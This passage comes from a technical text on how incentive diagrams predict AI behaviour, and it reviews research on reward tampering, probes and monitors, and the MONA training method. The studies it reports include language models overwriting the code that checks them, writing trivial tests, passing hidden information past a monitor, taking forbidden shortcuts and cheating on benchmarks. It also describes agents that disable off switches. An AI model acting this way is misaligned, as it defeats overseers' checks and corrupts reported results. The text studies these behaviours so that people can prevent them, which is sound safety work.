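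Training a network on a reading of its internal state can change that state. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used *probes* to discourage unwanted behaviour. Probes are simple formulas that detect a concept in a network's internal activity. They found that the representation of a concept can shift away from what the probe detects, disappear from the part of the network the probe reads, or remain there in a more complicated form that a simple probe misses.

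How reliable a probe remains after training depends heavily on how its score is used. Developers can use the score only to decide which outputs to encourage, or they can let training adjust the network's internal activity directly to lower the score. In experiments on reward hacking, the second method badly degraded the original probe even where the hacking stopped, but a new probe fitted to the trained network could still detect the concept. Across most of the settings tested, a newly fitted probe could still detect the concept, and the original probe stayed largely reliable under the first method.

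In another of their experiments, the reward for harmless answers came from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. At the same level of usefulness, the trained model gave fewer harmful answers than one rewarded using probes that training kept updating, and it was easier to monitor. Freezing the copy keeps the meaning of its internal numbers fixed, but those numbers no longer represent the acting model's own belief, so the reward depends on how the old copy interprets what the new model writes.

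### States that no observation reveals

A belief can contain no more information than the history it is based on. Suppose the owner also wants the floor under the sofa to be clean, but no sensor will ever show it. A robot given a correct model could still work out that cleaning there succeeds 80% of the time. But a robot that learns its model by predicting future observations has no reason to represent that part of the floor, because the dirt there never affects its observations. The reward program then has no belief about that part of the floor to reward.

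The designer can sometimes solve this by rewarding the agent only once it is nearly certain that it has finished the task. The robot then has a reason to move the sofa and look, if it can. But if no possible observation would make it nearly certain, it gets no reward whatever it does.

The fake-diamond gridworld is a favourable case for belief-based rewards because the agent sees accurately at the start and can later restore an accurate view by trying to add a fifth fake. Tracking the real diamond therefore helps a model predict the agent's observations, and a reward based on the model's beliefs can encourage the agent to move that diamond to the goal area.

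### Closing both routes

A designer can combine belief-based rewards with the TI-ignoring repair for reward function tampering. The agent then predicts its later beliefs with its current predictive model and scores them with its current reward function. If the cleaning robot can both cover its camera and rewrite its program, each action leaves its probability of a clean floor at 0.40 and subtracts 0.1 from its score. Both actions therefore score 0.30, compared with 0.68 for cleaning.

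The combination removes the incentive to tamper only if its assumptions hold, and it does not correct a badly chosen reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter include the agent's self-delusion in the state of the world. A reward function defined on states can therefore give its highest reward to a state in which the agent is deluded. If the owner writes a program that rewards the robot for believing that the display shows "clean", the robot will correctly believe this after covering the camera and will receive the reward.

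## Comparing the diagram's verdict with what trained agents do

A repair that removes an incentive from a diagram may not change what a real agent does. To check, researchers train agents, or test ones that are already trained, and compare their behaviour with the diagram's predictions.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares two set-ups whose diagrams differ in one arrow. Suppose the cleaning robot trains under design A, once in a room where it can reach the camera and once in a room where it can't. The diagrams are the same except that only the first has an arrow from the decision to *camera condition*. If one room were also larger or dirtier, the robot might behave differently for that reason instead.

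The agent must be the same in both rooms, with the same starting abilities, learning method and amount of training. The researchers must also measure the observed reward and the intended result separately. If the robot learns the optimal policy in each room, they will find:

| | Camera out of reach | Camera within reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" readings | 88% | 100% |
| Clean floors | 88% | 40% |

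The robot that can reach the camera looks like the better cleaner if we check only the readings. We also couldn't tell from the floors alone whether it was tampering or just bad at cleaning.

*Steering RL Training* describes a test of this form with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model earned reward for solving programming problems, but in one version of the environment it could also overwrite the function that checked its solutions. A model trained without this loophole served as the comparison. In every run with the loophole, the model learned to exploit it within about 100 training steps, and then did so 79% of the time in evaluation.

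### The learning method changes the diagram

The learning method has to stay the same because two methods can respond differently to the same environment. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions may be changed before they take effect, for example by a supervisor. For each learning method, they drew a diagram of the problem it in effect solves, which can differ from the diagram of the real environment.

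Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. This selection reflects everything that affects reward, including the supervisor, so their diagram allows for an incentive to avoid being overruled. Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, so its diagram has no such incentive. Sarsa has two versions in this setting. "Virtual" Sarsa learns from the next action its policy would choose and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the next action that takes effect, so it takes account of later interventions but not of one in the current step.

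In one experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

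| Method | Where it chose to act | In the simulation | In reality | Reward for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 3 |

Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An analyst whose diagram showed only the environment would have correctly predicted the behaviour of evolution strategies but been wrong about the other three methods. Langlois and Everitt considered Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices despite their low reward, because the supervisor could easily see these methods' attempts to exploit the flaw.

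Ignoring interventions also has a disadvantage. In a gridworld with an off switch, agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while agents trained with the other two methods learned to disable it. In another gridworld, where drinking whisky made an agent's later moves erratic, the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it and the others avoided it.

### MONA

The training method in *MONA*, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2025, also changes the agent's diagram without changing its environment. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise the sum of all rewards from that step on. MONA trains it to maximise only the immediate reward rᴵ plus an approval score rᴬ:

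$$\text{ordinary: } \max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max\ \mathbb{E}\big[r^I_i + r^A_i\big]$$

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. The overseer must not base the score on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans that make sense to the overseer.

Both diagrams contain the same chain of events, in which an action affects the next state, and that state affects the ones after it:

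$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

Under ordinary training, every reward in the chain is a utility node for the decision aᵢ, whereas under MONA only rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ are. The later rewards still occur, but they don't count towards this decision.

By the paper's theorem, an ordinary agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step to the end, while a MONA agent has one only on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ. The proof applies the path test for instrumental control incentives. Under ordinary training, the chain above passes through each later state to a utility node, whereas under MONA no later state or reward has a utility node as a descendant. As usual with this test, the incentives the theorem rules out are absent for any probabilities and utilities, but the theorem shows only that the graph allows the remaining ones.

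In the team's first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for a solution. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the solution and earned reward for passing its own tests. To measure the intended result separately, the researchers also ran each solution on a set of good tests not used in training.

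Easy tests make the later reward easier to earn, so ordinary training gives the model an incentive to write them. Both models tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing easy tests consistently. For one problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a function that sorted the list. Across ten training runs for each method, the ordinary model earned more observed reward but did worse on the good tests.

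The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

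The MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinary model scored higher, although the monitor rarely penalised either. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply but the MONA model's did not, so nationality was affecting the ordinary model's decisions. That model had learned to pass the information on in a form the monitor missed.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block its view with a box. The observed reward is 1 for each box in the hole, while the intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. Ignoring a penalty of 0.01 per step, an agent that pushes in one box scores 1 on both measures. An agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes scores 2 on observed reward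 and 0 on intended reward.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that the DeepMind team released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The MONA agent in this comparison received ideal approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that did the task correctly. Heath replaced this approval with the output of a simple trained classifier. The best such agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to tamper. A low rate of tampering is therefore weak evidence for a repair unless the agent can also do the task.

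### What MONA costs and what it leaves in place

A MONA agent will usually get less observed reward than an ordinary one, and some of the lost reward may be for good work. The paper gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught this move, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance. The loss depends on the quality of the approval. If the approval matches the value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it matches what a human expert would achieve from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because it judged their risks too low to justify the method's drawbacks.

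The path from the action to its approval remains, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking. It can also still use any exploit that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, it could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

The longer exploits return when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the team based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. This created a path from the summary through that decision to the approval score, and the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality.

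Even with good approval, the theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The first step of a long exploit may earn a high immediate reward. A short-sighted agent would take that step for that reward, and could then be able to complete the exploit.

### Language models in safety gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested finished language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. Most of these environments keep a visible score, called the observed reward, and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Each prompt showed the grid as text and listed the four possible moves, but did not state a goal or mention reward.

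In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can also step on a bucket that makes every plant look watered. Stepping on it corrupts the observation the program uses to compute the reward, much as covering the lens does for the cleaning robot.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
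| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

An agent that exploited the bucket would produce the gap seen for GPT-5-mini, but the gap doesn't show why the model used the bucket. The model lacked information about what earned reward, its observed reward was far below the maximum, and there was no version without the bucket for comparison.

Another gridworld, Absent Supervisor, has a short cut across a forbidden tile. The hidden score always includes a penalty for crossing the tile, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. An agent that maximised observed reward would take the short cut only when the supervisor was away. All four models preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was present, so the missing penalty cannot explain their choice.

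Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on four of the gridworlds, not including Tomato Watering. Before training, the models did badly on both observed reward and hidden score. Training the largest model on Absent Supervisor improved both but opened a gap between them, with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Encouraging the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and crediting each step separately did not prevent such failures.

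In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The two largest models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile, which gave them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had completed laps without any training on the task, had an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42. Laps therefore earned at least as much reward as the exploit, so the trained models had no incentive to prefer the exploit, but they found it first and never tried a full lap.

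Some behaviour looked safe because a model had misunderstood the grid. In Safe Interruptibility, a marked tile may shut the agent down, and the hidden score measures whether the agent accepts this instead of avoiding or disabling the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked the item up.

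### Useful and useless shortcuts

The benchmark in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to changing one arrow in the diagram for language models that are already trained. It has seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. Ten models attempted each of the eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the final state of the files to see whether the model had used the shortcut.

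In one pair of versions, the rules permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped to complete the task in only one. A diagram of the other version would have no arrow from the shortcut to task completion. Agents used the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it did not, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs that used the shortcut, out of 210 |
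|---|---|---|
| Permitted and useful | Works | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 1 |
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |

The models were allowed to use the shortcut both when it was useful and when it was useless. Comparing the two cases therefore provides evidence that they chose it partly because it helped, but less evidence about rule-breaking. Rule-breaking depended most on whether the official procedure worked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

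A diagram of these tasks needs a utility node, and task completion is the natural choice. This choice assumes that the models pursue task completion, which fits some models better than others. When the official procedure was blocked, the forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish, yet models did not take it in 173 of 210 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not use a shortcut in any version of the tasks, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 uses of a shortcut in the benchmark.

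In a follow-up on the three tasks with the highest rates, those two models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when they either had an approved way to report the problem or were reminded of the policy. The reminder did not change which actions would complete the task, so a diagram with task completion as its only utility node would not have predicted its effect.

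### Cheating rates of current models

Models now differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of cheating across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

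Gray Swan did not build its scenarios from influence diagrams. Its rates show how often a model cheats, but not which path to reward the model used or whether closing that path would stop the cheating. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on Gray Swan's test, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the model's rate as 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety.

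Changing the environment for the same models is more informative. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that evaluates the work. The models cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Thaman reports that simple measures to harden the environment cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the models less successful at the tasks. This supports the idea that removing paths to reward reduces cheating, though such measures may close several paths at once.

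### What each design can show

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same agent with and without a path to reward | *MONA*, *Steering RL Training* | Whether training on that path produces the behaviour | Whether other agents would learn it |
| Train different learning methods in one environment | Langlois and Everitt | Which decision problem each method solves | What a method does outside the cases tested |
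| Change one condition for finished models | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Whether the behaviour depends on that condition | What the models are pursuing |
| Test finished models in one condition | Tomato Watering, Gray Swan's scenarios | How often the behaviour occurs | Why it occurs |

Only the first design directly tests whether an incentive leads training to produce a behaviour. Even a positive result from that design doesn't mean that the incentive will always produce the behaviour, or that nothing else can.

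### Why an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient

An instrumental control incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies, but a trained agent has whatever policy its training produced, which may be far from optimal.

An agent may not learn to act on an incentive, because reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the agent tries. Suppose the cleaning robot under design A covers the camera in one decision out of 10,000 on average, and trains for 1,000 decisions. The chance that it never covers the camera in training is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. It will then probably learn to clean, although covering the camera would earn more reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes this effect in an experiment on whether models switch to a different action after failures. When switching was rare in a model's earlier training data, the model did not discover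 it during reinforcement learning and came to switch even less often.

Habits from earlier training can have the same effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gave models about 750 programming problems with exploitable flaws, and found that Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit them unless told to look for them. In the loan experiment, the DeepMind team once reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality, probably because it was already reluctant to do so before the training.

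An incentive is not necessary either, because an agent can pick up a behaviour by imitation, by misreading its surroundings or by settling on the first thing that works, as in Boat Race. It may also have learned a goal other than its training objective. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or manipulate the program that checked the answer. They learned to manipulate the program by imitating example solutions during fine-tuning, a stage that gave no reward for passing the check. Including the trick in 1% of the examples was enough.

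Removing an incentive therefore doesn't remove a behaviour that the agent has already learned. A robot that learned to cover its camera by copying another robot may keep covering it after its owner switches it to design B. Further training can correct this if the robot sometimes tries cleaning and gets more reward for it. The DeepMind team tested a similar case in Camera Dropbox by applying MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to do the task as intended, in about as many training steps as an agent trained from scratch.

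## Applying the method to systems with no written utility function

If a robot keeps covering its camera after its owner has switched it to design B, the diagram of design B does not predict its behaviour correctly. The utility node contains the reward that the owner now gives, but the robot does not pursue that reward. For many AI systems, nobody has written down what the system pursues, so an analyst who draws a utility node for one is guessing and needs evidence to support the guess.

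### Written objectives and learned aims

The easiest system to analyse is a planner that receives its utility function as code. It predicts each option's outcome and picks the option with the highest value. An analyst can read the parents of the utility node from the code. If the programmer edits the function, the planner's next choice can change without any training.

A language model has a written training objective but no written aim. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually train it further by rewarding, for example, answers that people prefer or programs that pass tests. The developers can inspect the code that computes these objectives, but that code runs only during training. The finished model consists of billions of numerical weights, no part of which is labelled as a utility function.

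### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to treating the reward as the trained system's utility. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent without generally becoming what the agent values. His claim covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not use a model of the environment. In the simplest of these, called REINFORCE, an agent sees an observation o, takes an action a and earns a reward r. Training then changes the weights θ by

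$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here α sets the size of the step, and the gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely, so a positive reward makes the robot more likely to repeat what it just did. The reward multiplies the change to the weights, but the policy doesn't have to receive it as an input. Turner compares reward to a chisel. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation may be about dirt and brushes rather than reward.

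He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His example of a task is eating pizza. The cleaning robot would have to choose between a dirty floor with a "clean" reading and a clean floor with a display that always shows "dirty". A robot that trained with the camera out of reach might choose the clean floor, even though the readings determined its reward throughout training.

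Defenders of the diagrams can reply that a diagram with the reward in its utility node describes what training favours, whatever the finished model pursues. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a basis for this reply by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, though the policy it produces generally does not count once training has stopped.

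The experiments in the previous section support both sides. In *Steering RL Training*, every model trained with a loophole learned to exploit it, as one would predict from a diagram of the training process. But in the loan experiment, a model failed to collect an accidental reward for mentioning nationality, and in *Countdown-Code*, models learned to cheat from examples that carried no reward for cheating.

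Promising a finished model a reward seems to have little effect. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two language models 240 times in total on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that gave the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, so those tasks left room for improvement. Still, success depends on ability as well as aims, and an experiment of this size could miss a small effect.

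An analyst can use the training reward as the utility node when asking which behaviour more training would reinforce. Using it to predict how a finished model will behave requires separate evidence about what that model learned. The essay *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the target states an agent acts to reach from the success metrics that shape it. When training ends, the metrics stop shaping the agent, but it still acts to reach its target states. In a system that keeps learning, as people do, both processes run at the same time.

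### Finding utilities by changing the rules

Kenton and colleagues also propose a way to find decision and utility nodes by experiment. Their diagrams give every variable a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule that determines the variable from its parents. For a decision, the mechanism is the policy. The method looks for policies that change when other rules change:

1. Hold all other rules fixed, change the rule for a variable W, and check whether the rule for another variable V changes in response.
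2. If it does, cut W off from everything it affects and repeat the test. If V's rule still responds, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means.
3. Cut V off from everything it affects instead. If V's rule now stops responding, it was responding because of V's consequences.
4. If the pair passes all these tests, label V a decision and W a utility.

Suppose an analyst does not know whether the cleaning robot pursues clean floors or clean readings. The robot cannot reach the camera, so its behaviour so far fits both goals. The analyst can disable the brushes, which changes the rule for *floor after*. They can also jam the camera so that it always reads "clean", and the reading no longer depends on the floor. After each change, the robot has time to learn its effects.

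| Camera | Brushes | Robot that pursues clean readings | Robot that pursues clean floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Work | Cleans | Cleans |
| Works | Disabled | Waits | Waits |
| Jammed on "clean" | Work | Waits | Cleans |
| Jammed on "clean" | Disabled | Waits | Waits |

With a working camera, both robots stop cleaning when the brushes stop working. This distinguishes them from a machine that runs its brushes on a timer, but not from each other. With the camera jammed, only the robot that pursues clean floors for their own sake still responds to whether the brushes work. The other robot pursues clean floors only for their effect on the camera reading. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the true utility node is missing from the diagram, the method labels that node's parents as utilities instead. It therefore labels *floor after* as the utility of the robot that pursues clean floors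 for their own sake, and *camera reading* as the utility of the other.

What the experiment shows depends on how the robot learns of the changes. Retraining the robot after each change shows what training favours, while only letting the finished robot watch the jammed camera shows what that robot pursues. A robot that cannot learn in either way would clean in all four rows, and the analyst would find no decision. A language model's prompt can describe a change, so the second kind of experiment is possible without retraining.

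The proof that the method finds the right diagram requires strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change, must not switch between equally good policies without a reason, and must be able to learn of each change. The experimenter must be able to make any variable follow any rule. The method can also fail when two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot assistant want the same outcome, the method merges them into one agent.

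Kenton and colleagues also use mechanism nodes to show the repaired recommender's flaw described earlier, that its click predictor may have learned from users whose opinions had already changed. The ordinary diagram is the same with or without this flaw, but mechanism nodes show the flaw as a path from the rule for how people react to posts, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy.

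### Scoring a candidate utility

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), indicates how much better a candidate utility function predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

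A system may pursue a goal imperfectly, so the measure does not assume optimal choices. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, it uses the most random policy that reaches that level. With a single decision, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid o) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, o])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', o])}$$

When β is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The score uses the β that best predicts the observed policy π. With n options, it is

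$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid O)\big] - \log \tfrac{1}{n}$$

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

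The cleaning robot has three options, so its maximum is log 3, or about 1.10. Applying the formula to the payoffs of designs A and B gives these scores:

| Observed behaviour | Score for clean readings | Score for clean floors |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans, camera out of reach | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always cleans, camera within reach | 0.005 | 1.10 |
| Always covers the camera, within reach | 1.10 | 1.10 |

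In the first row, both candidate utility functions favour the same action by the same amount, so no amount of data from that room can distinguish them. In the second row, cleaning is only slightly better than a random choice if the robot's utility depends on clean readings, so this candidate explains almost nothing.

The robot in the last row covers its camera, which is the worst option for a robot that wants clean floors. Its score for that goal is still positive because a system that always chooses the worst option is as predictable as one that always chooses the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that an analyst can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random choice, which would give this robot −1.10 for clean floors.

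An analyst with no particular utility function in mind can search a class of them, for example with a neural network that assigns a value to each state. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff and a goal region. As they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, an optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the best score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The highest-scoring utility is therefore not always the one that shaped the system. In this case, the policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the true reward did.

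A high score also doesn't show whether a system pursues a variable as a means or as an end. Suppose a set of variables S screens a decision off from a variable T, so that the decision affects T only through S. If the analyst allows any utility function over these variables, the score for S is at least as high as the score for T. When the camera is out of reach, the robot's actions affect the reading only through the floor, so a robot that pursues readings will score at least as high for the floor as for the reading. Jamming the camera, as in the earlier experiment, breaks the connection between the floor and the reading.

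Unlike the earlier method, MEG produces a degree instead of a yes or no, and it does not require the analyst to label some variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that relabelling the variables in essentially the same mouse model can change the earlier method's verdict. But MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions observed, and computing it requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment. The result also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any policy without randomness can get the maximum score for its own actions, so measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

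### The objection that goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to do so measure how well a chosen model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

One of their examples removes the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it, and MEG gives every behaviour a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards cheese. This is a problem if the score measures the strength of a desire. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as a measure of evidence, however, and on that interpretation 0 is the right result, because behaviour in a grid without cheese provides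 no evidence that the mouse is directed towards cheese.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or to keep the cheese from others. Each description can be made more specific, and no experiment tests all the resulting versions. The same is true of the robot, which might be trying to get the floor clean now, by tomorrow, or wherever someone is likely to look.

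Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on the other's, so the analyst needs a multi-agent diagram. Methods for solving such diagrams exist, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An analyst can avoid this computation by treating the second mouse as part of the environment, but may then draw the wrong conclusion about the first.

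They argue that reading goals from a network's internals does not avoid the difficulty, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, because the classifiers compared raw weights across separately trained networks instead of examining one network's activity while it ran.

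The two sides agree on part of the objection. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables are in the diagram. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only that the analyst left out the variable the system pursues. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if analysts state their assumptions, though they would prefer to study behaviour in realistic multi-agent simulations.

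An analyst can study a system's incentives without an objective account of its goals. The analyst only needs to know which of a few named candidate goals better predicts what the system will do when those goals favour different actions. The experiment with the jammed camera shows whether readings or floors are the better predictor, even if both descriptions could be more precise.

### Why correct feedback does not settle the aim

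Developers often cannot run such an experiment because they cannot check the outcome. Friedl and colleagues studied this problem in systems that answer questions. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. A system can therefore answer honestly even when it lacks the information to answer truthfully.

In the weather example, the training utility cannot depend on sunshine, because the developers do not observe it. Instead, an evaluator forms a best guess about sunshine from the weather report, and the system earns 1 if its answer matches that guess.

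Suppose that warm, dry days are usually sunny in the training region. The evaluator guesses "sunny" on such days, which is also the best guess anyone could make from the report. The developers later use the system in a desert, where dust hides the sun on 70% of warm, dry days. The system has information about the dust, but the evaluator does not.

| System | Answer in training | Reward in training | Answer in the desert | Evaluator's score in the desert | Correct in the desert |
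|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Sunny" | 1 | "Not sunny" | 0 | 70% |
| Imitates the evaluator | "Sunny" | 1 | "Sunny" | 1 | 30% |

Friedl and colleagues call the second system an *evaluation simulator*. Their impossibility theorem states that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system if four conditions hold:

- The training utility rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
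- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, in the sense that its guess always agrees with the best guess from what the system observes.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between systems that choose optimally in every training situation.

The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards the most probable answer and one that rewards the answer the evaluator would give. The second and third conditions ensure that the same policies are optimal for both functions in training, but not in every situation outside it. A system that is optimal for the second function in every situation is therefore also optimal for the first throughout training. It earns full reward, so an indifferent training strategy does not rule it out. Outside training, it still gives the answer the evaluator would give.

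The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as a limit on every strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour, but the theorem depends on indifference. Real training methods probably favour some policies over others that earn the same reward, for example simpler ones. However, Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so if a method favours honesty but nobody can establish this, the developers still cannot be certain of getting an honest system. The theorem shows that perfect feedback in training cannot rule out dishonest systems, not that such systems are likely.

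A second, stronger theorem covers evaluators' mistakes during training. Suppose evaluators consistently mistake warm, overcast days for sunny ones, and the system can learn this pattern. Every system that is optimal for the training reward will then repeat the mistake. The theorem holds when the answer affects only its own score and the best policy depends on how the world works. If the evaluators' mistakes are unpredictable, honest answers may still get the highest reward.

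Developers have some ways around the theorem. They can base the reward partly on the system's internal activity, as belief-based rewards do, if they can interpret that activity correctly. They can also test the system on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the evaluator, such as whether the sun shone on days when a hidden instrument was recording sunshine. An honest system and an evaluation simulator would answer differently whenever the evaluator was wrong. These tests provide evidence about similar questions, but they cannot cover questions that nobody can check.

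### A language model that draws its own diagram

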